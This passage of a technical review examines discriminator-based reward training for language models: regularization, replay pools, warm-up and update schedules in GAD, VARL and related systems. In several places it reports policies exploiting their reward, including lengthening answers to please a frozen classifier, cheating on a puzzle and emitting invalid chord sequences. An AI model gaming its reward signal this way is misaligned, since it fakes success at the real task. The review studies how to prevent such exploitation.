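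Smoothness can also reduce errors on unfamiliar texts. If the slope never exceeds L, the scores of two texts can differ by at most L times the distance between them, so a new text close to a training example can't receive a very different score. The same limit makes the classifier understate any real difference that depends on a small change, such as a single slang word.

If the penalty only shrinks all scores by the same factor, GRPO cancels the change when it divides by the standard deviation. The penalty helps a GRPO run only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores, or makes the classifier lose an outdated preference sooner. Damani and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so in their setup smaller score differences would mean smaller updates.

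A slope limit also wouldn't have stopped the clearest case of length exploitation. Wiliński and colleagues' frozen classifier added about 0.2 points per 100 extra tokens, which is already a gentle slope, but the policy gained so much because it could keep adding tokens.

### Tests of regularization

The robot experiments by Orsini and colleagues are relevant to text training because in both, no gradient passes from the reward through the discriminator's input. They compared several kinds of regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Spectral normalization did best overall. A gradient penalty did slightly worse, performing about as well as two ordinary techniques, dropout (which randomly disables parts of the network during training) and weight decay (which shrinks the network's weights).

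The near-tie suggests that much of the benefit comes from preventing the discriminator from memorizing the demonstrations, rather than from controlling its slope as such. The Dirac-GAN may also help explain the near-tie, because the slope of a linear classifier is its weight, which makes R1 and weight decay the same penalty. So a developer of a text classifier might get most of the benefit from weight decay and dropout, which don't require differentiating through tokens.

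Regularization made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks, but it mattered more on harder tasks and when people had supplied the demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator can overfit to the peculiarities of human behavior more easily than to those of a trained agent. If the same is true of text, studies that use one model's answers as demonstrations may underestimate the need for regularization. The human data covered only two tasks, though, and on both, spectral normalization performed worse than PUGAIL, a loss function that treats the policy's behavior as a mixture of good and bad.

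Two other features of these experiments limit how far their results apply to language models. Each task had only 11 demonstrations, so memorization was a much greater danger than it would be with thousands of texts. Most of the learning algorithms also trained a second network to predict future rewards. A smooth reward may make that prediction easier, but this benefit would not apply to GRPO, which has no such network.

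*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) also used spectral normalization in control tasks, where it appeared to improve stability and performance. The paper reports that it did not rigorously study the statistical significance of some of its design choices, so this adds only a little support.

On text, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues built ScratchGAN up one component at a time. Larger batches brought the greatest improvement, and regularizing the discriminator also helped substantially. They regularized it with dropout, weight decay and layer normalization, which rescales the activations within each layer. They added all three together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Weight decay was probably not essential, since the range of settings that gave good results included zero.

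The failures that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues report also fit the idea that memorization was the main danger. On a small dataset, the discriminator quickly overfit. Discriminators that read sentences in both directions could work, but they tended to overfit and gave the generator less useful feedback. Training the generator first against a simple discriminator and later against a more complex one also failed, so weakening the discriminator was not enough by itself. They suspect that the two models' abilities have to stay in balance, which is hard when one has trained separately.

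*Language Modeling with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) was an early test of gradient penalties on text. It examined two text generators that used WGAN-GP and found indications that training became more stable with weaker regularization or a modified penalty. This agrees with the Dirac-GAN example, in which a penalty can be too strong. But the generators predate the widespread use of pretrained language models, so the result offers little help in choosing a penalty for a discriminator with billions of parameters.

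## Replay, warm-up and paced updates

Developers can keep old policy text in the classifier's training data, train the classifier before the policy starts learning from it, or skip some classifier updates. These options fall between freezing the classifier and retraining it constantly on the policy's latest text. Experiments on text support the first two, but none of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of skipping updates.

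### How a classifier forgets

A classifier that trains only on the latest text can stop penalizing a failure soon after the policy stops producing it. Ma and colleagues describe a student that can answer a prompt correctly, hallucinate (make something up) or refuse. Suppose its failures have just shifted from mostly hallucinations to mostly refusals. The frequencies in the table are invented, and the scores follow from the density-ratio formula.

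| Answer | Teacher | Recent students | Current student | Best score, fresh negatives | Best score, half the negatives from recent students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Hallucinated | 10% | 45% | 5% | 0.69 | −0.92 |
| Refusal | 10% | 5% | 45% | −1.50 | −0.92 |

With fresh negatives, hallucinated answers get the highest score because the student now gives them less often than the teacher does. The next policy updates will push the student back toward hallucinating. If half the negatives come from recent versions of the student, both faults get the same low score.

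This happens even with a perfect classifier. A real classifier also stops being trained to score the hallucinated answers low once they disappear from its data, so their scores can rise as its weights change for other reasons.

Cai and colleagues, whose policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, build half of the critic's prompts from a buffer of all past policy answers and half from the current batch. The critic judges the old answers again, but only the new ones count toward the policy's rewards. As reported earlier, math accuracy dropped from 41.3% to 35.4% without the buffer. This drop is well beyond the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, so it is good evidence that forgetting can substantially reduce accuracy.

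### A pool of recent comparisons

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues at Meta published a version of GAD that also keeps old negatives. Each discriminator batch contains 256 comparisons, each made up of a prompt, GPT-5-Chat's answer and a student's answer. Standard GAD uses only fresh comparisons, while the new version draws half of each batch at random from a pool of 4,096 past ones. These replace fresh comparisons, so both versions do the same amount of discriminator training.

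The pool drops its oldest entries as new ones arrive, so at any point it covers only the previous 16 steps of a 748-step run. It can't supply the discriminator with examples of a failure that the student stopped producing 50 steps earlier. Any benefit therefore probably comes from steadier scores rather than from keeping old examples.

Their two-answer example, introduced earlier, illustrates the steadying effect. The teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the current student does the reverse. With fresh negatives, the best scores for A and B differ by 2.77. Now suppose that recent students gave each answer half of the time. With half the negatives from the pool, A makes up 35% of the negatives and B 65%, so the gap is

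log(0.80 ÷ 0.35) − log(0.20 ÷ 0.65) ≈ 2.01

A still scores higher, but the scores react less to the student's latest change.

In this example, however, the smaller gap would not change a GRPO update. If a group contains only two distinct scores, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whatever the gap. The pool affects training only when it changes some gaps more than others, as it does with the three kinds of answer in the table.

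Without that division, a pool should also reduce oscillation. In the simplified model from the theory section, half of the negatives no longer change with the latest policy update, so the score reacts about half as strongly. At β = 0.1, the policy could then move about 33% of the way to its optimum between refits, instead of 18%, before oscillations near the resting point began to grow.

### What the pool improved

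Ma and colleagues trained two students three times with each method. Within each pair of runs, both methods used the same warm-up checkpoint, data order and settings. Three judge models graded the students' answers to four sets of prompts. The table gives the average scores, where 50 means parity with a reference answer.

| Student | Judge | Fine-tuning only | GAD | GAD with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
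| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool's average gains over GAD range from 1.0 to 2.0 points. For the Qwen student, the gain was at least as large as GAD's own gain over fine-tuning. The pool scored higher than GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, but Ma and colleagues caution that these comparisons are not independent, because they share prompts and reference answers.

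The repeated runs make this better evidence than most in this field. But Ma and colleagues don't report answer lengths. In the original GAD experiments, the students whose answers lengthened most also improved most, so longer answers could explain part of the improvement here too.

The evidence that the pool made training steadier is weaker, because it comes from only one run of each method. Before every update, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's newly generated one.

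| Discriminator accuracy over 748 updates | GAD | GAD with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest value | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Dips below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

At each dip, the student's answers briefly scored higher than the teacher's, which can signal reward exploitation. The fall from six dips to one is encouraging, but six in 748 is already rare. Each discriminator was also paired with a different student, so differences between the students could explain the steadier accuracy.

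Ma and colleagues also had the two final discriminators score the same eight answers to each of 128 prompts. Their rankings of the answers to a prompt had an average correlation of 0.80, so the discriminators reward somewhat different answers. The study doesn't compare two ordinary GAD discriminators trained with different seeds, which might agree no better.

### When old negatives help

Old negatives make the score steadier, but they also make it partly out of date. Ma and colleagues express this trade-off as a condition. Their target is the ideal score for the current student. The variance is how much the learned score would differ between repeated training runs, and the bias is how far its average would lie from the target. Then

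average squared error = variance + bias²

They assume that fresh negatives cause no bias. The pool therefore gives a more accurate score if

variance with fresh negatives − variance with the pool > (bias from the pool)²

A pool would help if this inequality held, but Ma and colleagues measured neither side of it, so they haven't shown that it held for theirs. Their pool's bias is probably small, because a student changes little in 16 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001.

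Much older negatives could cause a larger bias. Return to the quirk that appears in 5% of human texts and 0.1% of the starting model's, and suppose that half of the negatives always come from the starting model. With a negligible KL penalty, the policy can come to rest only when the mixture of negatives matches the human rate:

½ × policy's share + ½ × 0.1% = 5%

The policy's share is then 9.9%, nearly twice the human rate. Keeping the starting model's text forever therefore brings back some of the overshoot that a frozen classifier causes. A pool that replaces old answers with newer ones avoids this, because it comes to resemble the policy's current answers as training settles. Wiliński and colleagues give the initial data half the weight in every refit, but their retrained runs ended with an AUC above 0.5 and so showed no sign of this overshoot.

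### VARL's buffers and accuracy threshold

In VARL, Damani and colleagues keep negatives for longer. Half of the discriminator's negatives come from a buffer of the latest answers that passed the check, and the other half come from a reservoir, a roughly uniform random sample of all passing answers so far. If the pass rate stays constant, the answers from any ten-step stretch make up about a tenth of the reservoir after 100 steps, and so about a twentieth of all negatives.

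The reservoir may help explain why the policy ended up cheating in only 1% of its answers on the countdown puzzle, even though 10% of the demonstrations cheated. Cheating answers from earlier in the run can stay in the reservoir after the policy has stopped cheating. If these answers made up 20% of the reservoir, the same arithmetic as for the quirk implies that the discriminator would keep penalizing cheating until the policy no longer cheated at all. This is a guess, since Damani and colleagues don't report what the reservoir contained.

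The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps before the policy starts to learn. After that, it updates only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 0.8, which is meant to keep it from becoming too strong for the policy to learn from.

The discriminator is effectively frozen while its accuracy stays above 0.8, so the policy can exploit its errors. Updates resume once the policy's answers bring that accuracy down to 0.8. This should limit exploitation, but the policy may still go too far before each update.

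Damani and colleagues used the buffers, the threshold and the 20-step warm-up to improve stability, but they didn't ablate any of them. We therefore can't tell from VARL's results which of these choices matter, or whether 0.8 is a good threshold.

### A similar rule in music

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) uses a comparable rule, but its model plays chords in real time to accompany a melody instead of generating text. The reward combines a score for how well the chords fit the melody, penalties for breaking fixed rules, and an adversarial reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the chords come from a real song.

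For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator updates once every five policy updates. After that, it updates only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1.0. In a run of 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator updated 40 times in the first phase and 27 times in the second.

An adversarial reward of 1.0 corresponds to a D of about 0.63, while a D of 0.5 gives a reward of only 0.69. The discriminator therefore stays fixed until the policy's chords seem more likely than not to be real. The music schedule is closer to freezing than VARL's, in which the discriminator resumes training much sooner, while it is still right almost 80% of the time.

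Wu and colleagues ran several ablations on this system:

- **Adversarial reward.** Over three seeds, a diversity score that roughly counts distinct chord patterns averaged 25.5 with the adversarial reward and 20.9 without it. Real songs scored 27.9. The share of melody notes that fit the chords was also slightly higher with the reward, at 0.497 against 0.477.
- **Training algorithm.** The main runs used PPO. With a version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, the adversarial reward raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6.
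- **Reward weight.** Doubling the weight of the adversarial reward lowered the share of fitting notes to 0.456 without raising diversity.
- **Discriminator input.** Diversity fell to 23.5 when the discriminator received the melody as well as the chords. Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra input made it easier to memorize training pairs.
- **Rule penalties.** Without them, the policy produced invalid chord sequences, although it still received the adversarial reward.

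These ablations are good evidence that a discriminator can preserve variety even if it rarely updates. But none of them changed the update rule, so they don't show that constant updates would have done worse. The invalid sequences are a warning, because a discriminator should easily learn to recognize them. More frequent updates might have stopped them, but the study didn't test this.

### Too strong or too weak

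The update rules in VARL and the music system keep the discriminator from learning too fast. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead tries to keep it from learning too slowly. The paper argues that one discriminator update per policy step leaves the discriminator undertrained, so the reward is noisy and easy to exploit. Its method takes several discriminator steps for each policy update, draws examples from buffers of past positives and negatives, and clips each token's reward to a fixed range.

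The earlier examples of arbitrary rankings and lagging classifiers suggest that both dangers are real. The task probably determines which one appears first at a given update rate.

The runs by Ma and colleagues suggest that a discriminator accuracy near 80% is not a problem in itself. Their discriminators were updated at every step and scored the teacher's answer higher in about 90% of pairs. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 81% on single answers. VARL's threshold also uses single-answer accuracy, so its rule would have skipped many of these updates, yet the students improved without it.

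### Warming up both models

Chi and colleagues tested GAD's warm-up on Qwen2.5 7B by removing the student's fine-tuning in one run and the discriminator's early training in another. GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Training | Prompts like those in training | Three other prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD with both warm-ups | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
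| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without the discriminator's warm-up, the student did no better than with fine-tuning alone. Chi and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between the two models, which kept the discriminator from giving informative feedback. An untrained discriminator also gives nearly arbitrary scores, which GRPO turns into full-sized updates. It is less clear why the discriminator didn't catch up later in the run and undo the effects of those early updates.

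Warming up the student improved results by 1.1 points on prompts like those in training but by only 0.3 on the others. According to Chi and colleagues, a discriminator can too easily recognize the answers of a student that hasn't been fine-tuned. Part of the gap may simply arise because a student that skips the warm-up also misses a pass of fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

However, starting with a well-trained discriminator is not enough. In the frozen GAD run, the student soon exploited a discriminator that had trained for two full passes.

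In the earlier comparison of losses, the pairwise loss led to better grades than the logistic loss. Chi and colleagues say it makes discriminator training more stable, but they report no measurement of stability. One possible reason is that the pairwise loss stays the same when all the scores for a prompt rise or fall by the same amount, so the discriminator may have less to relearn as the student changes.

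The differences in the warm-up and loss comparisons are all between 0.3 and 2.3 points, and Chi and colleagues don't report repeated seeds for them. The evidence is strongest for the discriminator's warm-up, because removing it hurt performance the most on both groups of prompts.

### The schedules side by side

The table lists the schedules from fewest to most classifier updates. Those that update the classifier at every policy step are sorted by how far back their stored text goes.

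| Method | Classifier updates during policy training | Older policy text in its training data | What ablations tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD, frozen version | None | Only the fine-tuned student's answers | Freezing against constant updates |
| Music accompaniment | 67 in 1,000 policy updates | None | The adversarial reward, but not the update rule |
| VARL | Only when accuracy is below 0.8 | Half from a recent buffer, half from the whole run | Neither the buffers nor the threshold |
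| GAD | Every policy step | None | Warm-up, loss and classifier size |
| GAD with the pool | Every policy step | Half from the last 16 steps | The pool against no pool |
| RARO | Every policy step | Half from all past answers | The buffer against no buffer |

All the direct tests of replay on text therefore use classifiers that update at every step. Even for these classifiers, the best amount of old text is unknown. Ma and colleagues report results for only one pool size and one mixing share. They describe variants that favor recent or poorly classified comparisons, but give no results for them. Their recency weighting could have made little difference with a 16-step pool, because the oldest entry would have had over 98% of the newest entry's weight.

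Replay and skipped updates may partly substitute for each other. A classifier forgets only when it updates, so one that rarely updates can keep penalizing old failures without a replay buffer, though it will be slow to penalize new ones. Testing this would take four runs on the same task, pairing each update schedule (constant or threshold-based) with each set of negatives (fresh only, or fresh and old mixed).
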